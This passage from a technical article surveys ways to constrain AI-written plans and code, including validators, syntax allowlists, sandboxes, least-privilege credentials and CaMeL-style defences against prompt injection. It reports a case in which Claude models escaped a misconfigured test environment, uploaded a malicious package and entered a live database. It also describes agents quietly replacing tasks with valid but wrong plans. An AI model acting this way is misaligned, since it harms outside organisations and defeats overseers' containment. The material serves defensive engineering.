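    "action": {"shoot", "retreat", "patrol"},
}

def valid(node):
    if node.kind in LEAVES:
        return node.name in LEAVES[node.kind]
    return (node.kind in {"selector", "sequence"}
            and all(valid(child) for child in node.children))
```

A leaf passes if its name is on the list, and an inner node passes if it is a selector or a sequence and all its children pass.

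Validation doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it works with any model, including one available only over the internet. It also avoids the distortion that masking causes. If the software discards each invalid plan and asks again from scratch, the plans it accepts follow the distribution Q exactly. In the example above, 31% of attempts are valid, so the software needs about three attempts on average, and 97% of the accepted plans contain `shoot`. If only one plan in 10,000 is valid, however, the software needs about 10,000 attempts on average, and a mask is the practical choice.

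### A robot that publishes its own rules

Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, tested validation on behaviour trees for robots. A server on the robot's side publishes what they call a contract, which lists:

- the robot's skills, with the type of each parameter and the conditions under which a skill succeeds, fails or keeps running;
- the permitted tree operators, such as sequence, selector and parallel;
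- optional templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn until the robot finds an object.

A person gives an instruction in ordinary language and doesn't need to know any of this. Claude Code, a coding agent, reads the contract and the names of the objects and rooms, then writes a tree and sends it to the server. The tree is a structured plan, even though a coding agent writes it.

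The server checks that the text is a behaviour tree, that it contains only permitted operators and listed skills, and that the parameters have the right types. If any check fails, the server returns a specific error message, and the agent may retry up to five times. The agent cannot change how a skill works or get around the server.

Salfity and colleagues tested an agent on 110 tasks in a simulated home. Sixty covered five kinds of task, such as looking for bread in two places and putting it on a table, and the other 50 varied the wording of the instructions. They ran every task with and without the templates, using both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller open model Gemma4:31b, for a total of 440 runs. The table combines both sets of tasks.

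| Result, out of 110 tasks | Sonnet, no templates | Sonnet, templates | Gemma, no templates | Gemma, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tree was valid | 108 | 110 | 97 | 99 |
| Robot achieved the task | 101 | 106 | 55 | 91 |
| Agent never produced a valid tree | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Valid tree failed while running | 7 | 4 | 37 | 8 |
| Valid tree finished but missed the goal | 2 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

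Without templates, Gemma eventually produced a valid tree for 105 tasks, but only 55 of those trees carried out the instruction correctly. Most of the others failed while running, usually because their logic was wrong. For example, a tree might include a pick-up action when the robot's gripper was already full.

Gemma failed most often on searches, where the tree has to try a second place if the first is empty. Without templates, it succeeded in none of the 12 tasks that involved finding an object and placing it somewhere else, and with templates it succeeded in 7. Even without templates, it succeeded in 11 of 12 tasks with simple instructions to fetch an object from a known place. When the instruction contained a condition such as "only if needed", Gemma succeeded in 2 of 10 tasks without templates and 6 of 10 with them.

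With the templates, Gemma more often failed to produce any valid tree, and Sonnet completed 10 tasks that required moving an object from one known place to another, down from 12.

The study measures the effect of adding the templates but not the effect of the contract, because every run used the contract. The study also did not test agents that wrote free-form code.

The method also worked on a physical robot, a wheeled Husarion Panther with different skills and a different tree format. Salfity and colleagues gave it 14 tasks and judged the results by watching. Both models produced a valid tree every time, sometimes after a retry. Without templates, Sonnet completed all 14 tasks and Gemma lost only half a mark. Adding templates did not improve the results. Sonnet took 50 to 70 seconds to read the contract and write a tree, and Gemma took 130 to 140. In early tests, an agent that had already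 read the contract needed only 5 to 10 seconds.

### Valid plans that do the wrong thing

Salfity and colleagues also made ten requests that the robot had no skills for, such as speaking, counting objects or following somebody. The right response was to build no tree. In simulation, Sonnet refused seven of the ten and Gemma refused five. On the physical robot, each model refused seven.

In most of the other cases, the agent built a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For example, when asked to call the lift, it combined `Navigate` and `Wait`. Both skills are in the contract, so the server would not reject the tree, even though neither skill calls the lift. When the request was to ask a person's name, both models only replied in the chat. Gemma also wrote one tree that referred to objects missing from the simulated home, including a television.

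Gemma refused more often on the physical robot. Salfity and colleagues think this is because that robot had fewer skills, so the agent had less to improvise with. Ten requests are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a contract doesn't stop an agent from quietly replacing the task. Salfity and colleagues suggest separately checking whether the plan matches the person's intention.

JSON tool calls have the same weakness. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without a mask, the output of four models matched the schema 79% to 93% of the time, and with a mask all five reached 100%. The mask also corrected some of the content, as two models that had written a price as text gave the right number with the mask.

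But one task required two calls, a web search and an email, and the smallest model made only the search, with or without the mask. The schema required at least one call, so the search alone was valid output. Another model made both calls under the mask, but its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The automatic scoring gave it full marks because it checked only that the email had a body.

Permitted actions can also combine into something harmful. Suppose the guard's `retreat` action runs to the nearest safe room, which on one level of the game is an infirmary full of wounded allies. A model writes this branch:

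```
sequence:
    condition: enemy_visible
    action: retreat
    action: shoot
```

The validator above accepts a branch in which the guard sees an enemy, runs to the infirmary and, if the enemy follows, opens fire among the beds. Retreating to the infirmary is harmless, and so is shooting in an empty corridor. The designer therefore can't prevent the shooting in the infirmary by removing an action from the list without losing something the guard needs.

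A stricter check can take the situation into account. Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, extended constrained decoding from the form of a plan to its meaning. While the model writes, their software tracks facts such as what the robot is holding and which containers are open. It rules out any action whose preconditions don't hold, so the model has to open a closed dishwasher before putting dishes into it. The software also enforces whatever part of the goal somebody has encoded.

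Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested constraints on plans for 100 simulated household tasks, using Llama 3.1 8B. Without constraints, one of the 100 plans ran to the end. Constraining only the form of the plans did not change that number, because most were already well formed. When the preconditions and goals were also enforced, all 100 plans ran to the end and 47 achieved the task.

A similar rule could forbid `shoot` whenever the guard is in the infirmary. A designer could put this rule in the grammar engine, the validator or the `shoot` action itself, but someone would first have to notice that `retreat` leads to the infirmary.

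## Limiting what model-written code can do

A list of permitted functions in the prompt doesn't limit the guard's Python program, because the interpreter has no access to the prompt and Python's built-in features can access the rest of the machine.

*MoMHa* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the software that surrounds another model. The system's safety check bans at least 16 modules, including `shutil` for files, `subprocess` for starting other programs and `socket` for the network. It also bans the function `open`, which opens files for reading or writing and needs no import.

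Models also stray from the list in harmless ways. In the tests in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, models received a Python module containing the functions they were meant to call. When asked for the three most populous countries in a set, they often answered from memory instead of calling the functions.

### Checking the syntax tree

Before Python runs a program, it parses the text into a syntax tree, whose nodes are constructs such as an `if`, a function call or a name. A developer can parse the model's program in the same way and reject it unless every node is on an allowlist. This function does that for the guard, assuming the model writes only the body of `guard()`:

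```python
import ast

NODES = {ast.Module, ast.If, ast.Expr, ast.Call, ast.Name, ast.Load}
NAMES = {"low_health", "enemy_visible", "shoot", "retreat", "patrol"}

def valid(program):
    return all(
        type(node) in NODES
        and (not isinstance(node, ast.Name) or node.id in NAMES)
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(program))
    )
```

The guard's original `if` statement passes. The line that empties the saved game fails because it uses the name `open`, text constants, and attributes such as `.close`, none of which are permitted. Loops and function definitions fail too, so every accepted program finishes as long as the five functions do.

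The function that aims ahead of a running enemy also fails, because it needs assignment, arithmetic and attributes. The designer can add these to the list, but has to consider the risks of each one. With arithmetic, for example, a program could try to calculate `9**9**9`, a number with about 370 million digits, and the game would freeze while Python worked on it.

A blocklist permits everything except what it names, so it restricts the language less than an allowlist but lets through anything its author forgot. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) combines the two in an agent that answers questions about medicines. The agent's check bans `while` loops, classes and several other constructs, and permits only listed built-in functions. It rejected fewer than 1% of the model's programs, and in those cases the agent fell back on an ordinary search. Programs that look up drug information rarely need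 a class, so the restrictions could be more limiting on other tasks.

*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested a configurable allowlist on 164 safe programs and 470 unsafe ones. A model created the unsafe programs by inserting flaws, such as endless loops, into safe code, and people reviewed the results. The software blocked all 470 unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the safe ones. It added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to a program's running time, and 520 milliseconds in the worst case. In a separate test, all 361 programs gave the right output, but Shinde and colleagues had chosen programs that fitted the allowlist, so this result doesn't show how much ordinary Python the list excludes.

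With a syntax check, the developer has to trust the parser, the list and every function on it. If `retreat` has a flaw, every accepted program can trigger it.

### Running the program in a reduced interpreter

A developer can also replace the interpreter with one that supports only certain functions and returns an error for any other call. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, built one for smolagents, its library for agents that write code. The interpreter goes through the syntax tree one operation at a time, blocks imports by default and limits the number of operations.

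This interpreter runs on the agent's own machine, and Hugging Face's *Python code executors* warns that it "is not a security sandbox" and tells developers to run untrusted code in a remote executor. The security company NCC Group advises against allowing extra imports. It recommends limiting the model's Python to tool calls, logic, arithmetic and text handling, and putting any access to databases or the internet into separate tools with their own limits.

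Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21* is an experimental interpreter written in Rust that does not use the standard Python interpreter. A program it runs can reach files, environment variables and the network only through what the developer explicitly grants. The developer must trust the new interpreter and each of those grants.

Reduced interpreters start quickly. Pydantic's *Monty* page gives the company's own timings for starting up and completing one agent run: about 1 millisecond for Monty, 900 for a local Docker container and 1,900 for a remote sandbox service. The difference matters much more to an agent that writes new code at every step of a game than to one that writes its whole policy beforehand.

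Some tools let the developer choose how much access model-written code has. DSPy, a framework for building software around language models, includes an interpreter that has no access to the host's files, network or environment variables by default. The developer can use separate settings to allow reading or writing at particular paths, access to particular variables, and use of the network.

### Isolating the program in a sandbox

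A sandbox can limit what a running program can reach without restricting the programming language. *AgentBay* (2025) describes the usual measures, which block dangerous requests to the operating system, file writes, network connections and the creation of new processes. It also notes that a container can isolate a game engine, such as a Minecraft server, so that a crash doesn't affect the host.

A program run in a container loses little expressive power. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) gives models a container with a terminal, a file editor and an ordinary Python interpreter, and lets them obtain any other software a task requires.

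If the guard's program runs in a container and the saved game is outside it, the line that empties `savegame.dat` only creates an empty file inside the container. But if the designer gives the container write access to the game's folder, perhaps so that the program can read the level map, the same line erases the saved game.

A sandbox also doesn't check the content sent through the channels a developer allows. For example, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits e-mail, a program can still send private data in a message that looks ordinary. *AgentBouncer* (2026) adds a finer check for coding agents. It examines file accesses as they happen and has a language model decide whether the task needs them. The model is instructed to deny access to private keys and token files unless the task explicitly requires it. The developer then has to trust the model's judgement, as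 well as the operating system, the sandbox software and its configuration.

### A simulation connected to the internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. The model was told in every prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

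In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of nearly 1,900, using credentials it had found during the task. It later uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

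The models acted through tool calls, so every action had a structured form, but neither that form nor the statement in the prompt kept them inside the simulation. What they could reach depended on the network settings, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The models' conduct still affected how much harm they did. Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and at the time considered them closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and discounted evidence that the systems were real. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the episode.

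To test whether a written reminder could have stopped Mythos 5, Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with an added instruction to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the instruction was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since then. A closed network connection doesn't become less effective as the conversation gets longer.

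### Credentials that permit little

The Mythos 5 incident also shows why it matters which passwords, keys and tokens a program can find, since other systems accept a valid credential from anyone who holds it. A developer can therefore follow the old security principle of least privilege and give the agent an account with only the permissions its task needs.

Suppose the guard's program connects to an online game server with an account that can move one character and read the level map. Even if the program gets past the syntax check and the sandbox, the server will reject a request to delete a player's save. This restriction leaves the full programming language available. But if a legitimate task needs a permission the account lacks, someone has to grant it or do that step by hand. The developer has to trust the server to enforce the permissions, and has to keep more powerful credentials out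 of the program's reach.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces permissions outside the model and tests them as if an attacker already controlled the model. The test inserts the malicious tool call directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the attack would have worked on a particular model. Some actions need a person's approval, and the strict setting denies these altogether.

### Tracking where data came from

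An agent may have permission to send messages and still send the wrong one because of something it has read. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail, a web page or another text that the agent will process. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, limits what such text can do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the untrusted text, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
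2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It passes any untrusted text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an e-mail address.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and values computed from others carry that record with them.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

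Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker posts a false address for Bob in the channel. The privileged model has already written the program, so the attacker can't add a step but can change the address the program uses. A policy that accepts only recipients from a trusted source blocks the outgoing message.

The same policy also blocks the message when nobody has tampered with the channel, because Bob's real address comes from the same place. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and their own extension of it each blocked 17.

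When the model writes the program before any data arrives, it has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, and the program can't take a step that the model didn't foresee. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on industrial tasks that a main agent divides among four others. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

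Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a different set of tasks, with 949 attacks on each model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Most of the improvement came from older models. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, though stronger attacks might have. They set no policies on the tool calls, so these figures measure only the effect of separating the program from untrusted text.

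The remaining attacks succeeded when one agent handed work to another. The first agent copied untrusted text into its request, and the second agent's privileged model read that text as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the interpreter so that agents must pass such text separately from their instructions. After this change, no attacks succeeded, but the average success rate on the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

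### Checking the program's types

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) check the code before it runs instead of tracking data while it runs. In their system, TACIT, the model writes programs in a safe subset of the language Scala. To open a folder, contact a website or start another program, the code needs a capability, a value that grants permission for that particular action. The compiler tracks which capabilities each function uses.

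A program receives secret text in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities. The program can count the words in a secret document, but the compiler rejects any attempt to send the text over the network. If the program prints the result, the user sees it, but the model receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)".

Odersky and colleagues gave MiniMax M2.5 eleven requests to reveal secrets, some with a false justification. The model revealed them in eight cases without the wrapper and in none with it. In ordinary tasks with hidden attacks, the wrapper didn't reduce the share of correct answers.

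They also compared TACIT with CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with prompt injections.

| Model | Kind of task | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Office work | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Slack messages | 48.6% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high | Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% |
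| o4-mini-high | Office work | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| o4-mini-high | Slack messages | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini-high | Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Each system let through one of 1,926 attacks. TACIT's failure was arguably a scoring error, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel. Neither system consistently completed more tasks. Each led by a wide margin in some comparisons, so it is hard to say which design interferes less with completing tasks.

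TACIT's guarantee depends on the compiler, the library that defines the capabilities and the software that runs the program. It doesn't cover external commands that the program starts, because the compiler can't check what they do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a small language for agents, with a formally verified interpreter that controls where information can flow. It also reports gaps in CaMeL's defences. Some of the banking tasks in the paper's tests still required a weaker defence, but the language requires the programmer to state each exception explicitly.

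### Where restricted code meets a structured plan

CaMeL uses a much smaller version of Python that excludes arbitrary `while` loops. Nikolaou and colleagues could describe its programs using only tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops. Their extension, CaMeLoT, turns each program into a finite state machine and checks it before the first tool call, much as a designer can check a behaviour tree.

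The checker treats a loop as if it could run any number of times. This keeps the state machine finite, but the checker may reject a safe program as a result. CaMeLoT could check 22 of 28 CaMeL policies before the run. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file.

The checker can also enforce an order of actions, which CaMeL's policies can't easily do because they consider one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for responding to a cyberattack, including one that disconnected a computer before getting approval. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the rules were chosen to go beyond what CaMeL can express. A similar rule, that `shoot` must never follow `retreat`, would reject the branch in which the guard shoots in the infirmary.

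*Operationalizing CaMeL* suggests replacing Python altogether with a domain-specific language that has bounded loops and simple conditionals. It points out that Python programs are hard to analyse in advance because types are determined only at run time and programs can inspect and change themselves.

The guard's syntax allowlist leaves an even smaller language, with five names, function calls and `if`. If each accepted program calls one action per tick, it is a decision tree written in Python, and decision trees can express the same controllers as plain behaviour trees. Code and structured plans therefore differ only in degree, and each construct a designer adds to the allowlist makes the program more like free-form code. TACIT keeps much more of its language, including recursion and functions that take other functions as arguments, but restricts what the program can affect.

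A structured plan stops limiting what an agent can do once one of its actions can run a script. If the guard's behaviour tree had a `run_script` action, only that action's interpreter, sandbox and credentials would limit what the script could do.

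## How the format affects task success and cost

Removing a construct from a programming language makes an agent's programs easier to check but may make some tasks harder to complete. How much worse an agent performs without code depends mainly on how many tools the task needs and how the agent has to combine them.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared their agent CodeAct, which writes and runs Python code at each turn, with agents that wrote either one JSON tool call or one line of text in a fixed format per turn. They tested all three formats with the same 17 models and tools.

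### Where CodeAct's advantage came from

In the first test, each task needed a single call, so loops and variables didn't help. Code was the best of the three formats for only 8 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, got 82.7% of its calls right in JSON and 76.7% in Python.

The second test had 82 tasks that usually took several calls to several tools, in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of these with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with Python and 7.6 with JSON. The headline figures for CodeAct, up to 20% higher success (in percentage points) and up to 30% fewer actions, correspond to this model's results.

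Other models gained less from Python. The nine commercial models solved an average of 38.4% of the tasks with Python and 29.4% with JSON, though one of them, Claude Instant, did 11 points worse with Python. The eight open models solved at most 16% of the tasks in any format, too few to show much about the formats.

To convert ten hotel prices into euros and name the cheapest hotel, a JSON agent that makes one call per turn needs ten turns for the conversions alone. A program can convert all ten prices in a loop, compare them and print the cheapest hotel's name. Wang and colleagues stopped every run after ten turns, so some JSON agents may have failed because they ran out of turns. Newer models can send many JSON calls in one reply, which removes part of this disadvantage.

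### The same requests in JSON and Python

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* repeats the comparison with 14 models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between November 2024 and July 2026. It uses 309 requests from BFCL v4, a public benchmark of function calling. Each model received every request twice, with the same functions provided once as JSON schemas and once as a Python module. An answer counted as correct if it made every required call with the right arguments. Few other studies give the same model the same task in both formats.

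Code matched or beat JSON in 11 of the 14 models, but its average was slightly lower.

| Model | Correct with JSON | Correct with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
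| Average of all 14 models | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Average without GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini | 78.0% | 82.3% |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the two characters `\n` where a script needed a new line, so Python rejected every script they wrote that was longer than one line. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano did not have this problem, though they came out seven months before GPT-5.4-mini. This conflicts with the paper's explanation, which attributes the problem to the models' age.

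The test also ended after the first script, so the models never received their error messages. An agent like CodeAct could have corrected the line breaks on its next turn. These three models would therefore probably do better in practice.

The 10.6-point gains of GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra also need careful interpretation, because both models scored lower with JSON than the much older GPT-4o. With Python, they scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o did with JSON.

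### Long chains and many calls at once

Three smaller tests covered situations where code might help most. The first used 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which each call needs the result of an earlier one. On chains of at least 12 calls, Python scored 18.8 points higher than JSON. Across all the chains, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8% with JSON and 96.2% with Python.

Over all lengths and models, however, JSON averaged 87.9% and Python 85.3%. Seven models did better with JSON, six did better with Python, and GPT-5 scored the same with both. GPT-4.1 accounts for much of the difference in the averages, because its line-break mistake cut its score from 98.1% with JSON to 40.4% with Python. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also fell, from 88.5% to 73.1%, which contradicts the paper's statement that every Anthropic model did at least as well with Python as with JSON in all three smaller tests.

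In the second test, models had to make 7 to 48 independent calls, such as looking up the population of each country on a list. Ten of the 14 models made every call in both formats. GPT-5 benefited most from code, rising from 71.9% with JSON to 96.9% with code, because with JSON it began to leave out calls when a request needed more than 13.

Claude Sonnet 5 reached its limit at a much higher number of calls. Using JSON, it made every call when up to 70 were required, but did so in only 75% of cases at 72 calls and in none at 100. Using Python, it made every call at 72 and 100. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls in JSON, so the limit is specific to certain models rather than inherent in JSON.

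The third test mixed the right functions with unrelated ones, for a total of 128. Compared with a short list, JSON's average fell by 2.3 points, while Python's rose by 5.5, from 72.6% to 78.1%. The paper presents this as evidence that code handles a crowded list better, although Python's average was still below JSON's 81.3%.

Code can also save tokens and time. A JSON reply repeats the function name and field names for every call, while a program can put one call inside a loop. The Python instructions were longer, so code used fewer tokens than JSON only above about 26 parallel calls. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097. On the chains, 13 of the 14 models finished sooner with Python, but GPT-5 reasoned at such length that it took 2.8 times as long.

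### Functions that only repeat their arguments

Each function in this benchmark only returns the arguments it received, so the scores measure how well a model writes calls, not how well it completes tasks.

This matters most for the chains. One request asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then for the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. In simplified form, the model's script was:

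```python
circumference(radius=7)
side = 2 * math.pi * 7
square_perimeter(side=side)
```

The second call doesn't use the result of the first. The model could apply the formula without calling the function, so it computed the value itself and passed that to the second call. It couldn't do this if the first function looked up a hotel price or read a robot's sensor.

An ordinary program would pass the returned value directly to the next call, as in `square_perimeter(side=circumference(radius=7))`. Passing values this way is the main practical reason to chain calls in code, but the benchmark didn't test it. The 18.8-point lead on long chains therefore shows only that models can write many related calls in one script when they can calculate the intermediate values themselves.

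A real task may also produce an unexpected result, such as an empty list of hotels. A JSON agent receives each result before it chooses its next call, so it can respond to an empty list. An agent that writes a program has to include a branch for that case or run a second program.

### Why cost can change when success does not

Developers disagree about which tools to give coding agents. The 2024 SWE-agent paper reported that special file-editing tools raised the success rate by 10.7 percentage points over a plain command line. The later mini-SWE-agent completed more than 74% of a standard set of software repairs using only the command line. Companies that let agents call outside services through code report that this cuts token use by 98% or 99%.

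Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested three sets of tools in the same two agents: Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. An agent had one of the following:

- its usual tools, which include a command line and structured tools for reading and editing files;
- a command line and tools for reading and searching, but none for editing;
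- a single tool that runs Python and shell commands, and remembers variables between calls.

The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as processing data or training a small model, and 100 repairs to existing software. They attempted every task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the single code tool with whichever of the other two sets was cheaper.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in success | Change in cost |
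|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | None | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7%, possibly chance |
| Repairs | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4%, possibly chance |
| Repairs | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Chance could explain every difference in success rate. Depending on the agent and the kind of task, 74% to 95% of tasks had the same outcome in all nine attempts. A model's success usually depends on whether it can find the bug and write the correction, not on which of these tools it uses to open files.

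The developer pays for every token the model reads or writes, so cost depends on how the agent carries out a task. Yang and colleagues traced Codex's savings on repairs to two behaviors. It bundled several lookups into one program, which cut the average number of tool calls per run from 22.9 to 17.1, though the number of requests to the model stayed at about 18. Its programs also printed only the parts of a result that it needed, which cut the 99th-percentile length of a tool's output from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. As a result, Codex used 24.8% fewer input tokens.

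Claude Code wrote 39.9% more output tokens on repairs when it had only the code tool, because it had to write a program to make each change. Its usual editing tool takes just a file name, the old text and the new text. The increase was greater on repairs that required more editing.

Most of the extra cost for Claude Code came from failed attempts. On the 49 repairs that it usually solved with every set of tools, the single code tool cost only 4.1% more. On harder repairs, the agent often worked for a long time before failing, so the extra cost added up.

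However, all three sets of tools let the agent run code, so the experiment tests whether a coding agent also needs structured file-handling tools, not how structured plans compare with free-form code. Codex has no setting that disables its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues asked it in the prompt not to use that tool. They found that fewer than 1% of recorded calls used it anyway.

The format affected success much more in CodeAct's 82 tasks than in Yang and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that CodeAct's JSON agents couldn't write loops and had only ten turns, while Yang and colleagues' agents could run code with any of the three sets and had an hour per attempt. An inefficient format can lower success by making an agent reach its limit on turns or output. If the limit is generous, the inefficiency mostly raises the cost.

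### Whether a required format harms reasoning

A model that answers in JSON has to solve the problem and follow the format. Tam, Wu and colleagues found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that format requirements made five models worse at reasoning. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's hardly changed. JSON improved results on some classification tasks, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

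Part of the harm came from the order of the fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON always put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so the model gave its answer before writing its reasoning. When Tam and colleagues let models answer in text and then convert the answer to JSON, most models did almost as well as with text alone.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, describing a schema or mentioning JSON. Kurt wrote a new prompt with an example in the right format and a schema that put the reasoning first. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B solved 73% of the letter problems when it wrote JSON freely and 77% when software enforced the format.

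Kurt works for .txt, a company that sells structured generation, and reran the tests on only one of the five models. The blog post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) accepts most of this criticism of the original study but still concludes that requiring a format can hurt performance.

The dispute mixed up the effect of asking for a format with the effect of enforcing it through constrained decoding. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two separately by having six open models answer mathematics, science and logic questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% in ordinary text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding also enforced that format. Most of the loss therefore appeared with the request alone.

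Three of the four commercial models showed no such loss. Without enforcement, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did between 1.2 and 2.5 points better on average with a format than in ordinary text. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

Enforcing an unusual format could still lower scores sharply. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Enforcing JSON caused no such drop, perhaps because OpenAI had trained the model mainly on JSON.

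### Long forms and short output limits

The length of the required form may explain why studies disagree about the same model. Claude Haiku 4.5's score did not drop in Lee and colleagues' tests, but it fell 36 points on hard mathematics problems in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). Fan's form had fields for the known values, the approach, each step, a check of each step, and the answer. Much of the drop disappeared when the model had enough room to finish.

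| What Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote | Output limit | Replies cut off | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 2,048 tokens | 0% | 88.7% |
| Long JSON form | 2,048 tokens | 49% | 52.5% |
| Long JSON form | 4,096 tokens | 9% | 81.7% |
| Long JSON form | 8,192 tokens | 2% | 84.0% |

A short form with one field for reasoning did not reduce Haiku's accuracy. To check that the longer instructions weren't the cause, Fan also asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, and Haiku got 80.7% right within the smallest limit. The accuracy of GPT-4o mini, an older model, fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long form, even though none of its replies were cut off.

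Fan argues that a format lowers accuracy when the task leaves the model little ability to spare for it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this account, scoring 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in the long form. But two later repeats with the long form scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed the same, but the repeats leave some doubt about whether the model is unaffected by the format.

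The evidence for stronger models is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in the long form, a difference of seven problems that may be due to chance. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons before writing its visible answer, it solved 94.7% in the long form. Fan also cites an earlier analysis by Yuan and colleagues, which found no effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

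When an agent uses JSON tool calls, whether the model can reason before a call affects its accuracy. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, the model wrote only the arguments and got 10% right, compared with 60% in free text. Anthropic's interface lets a model write text before a call, and Haiku got 88% right with a function call, about the same as without one.

A developer can separate reasoning from formatting in several ways. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer in text and then convert the answer in a second request. This was more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and less accurate in two, but it took twice as many requests. Letting the models think first improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines reasoning and formatting in a single reply. The model reasons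 freely until it writes a trigger token, and the software then enforces the format. Sathi and Tiwari's small models likewise wrote working behaviour trees only when they could reason briefly first.

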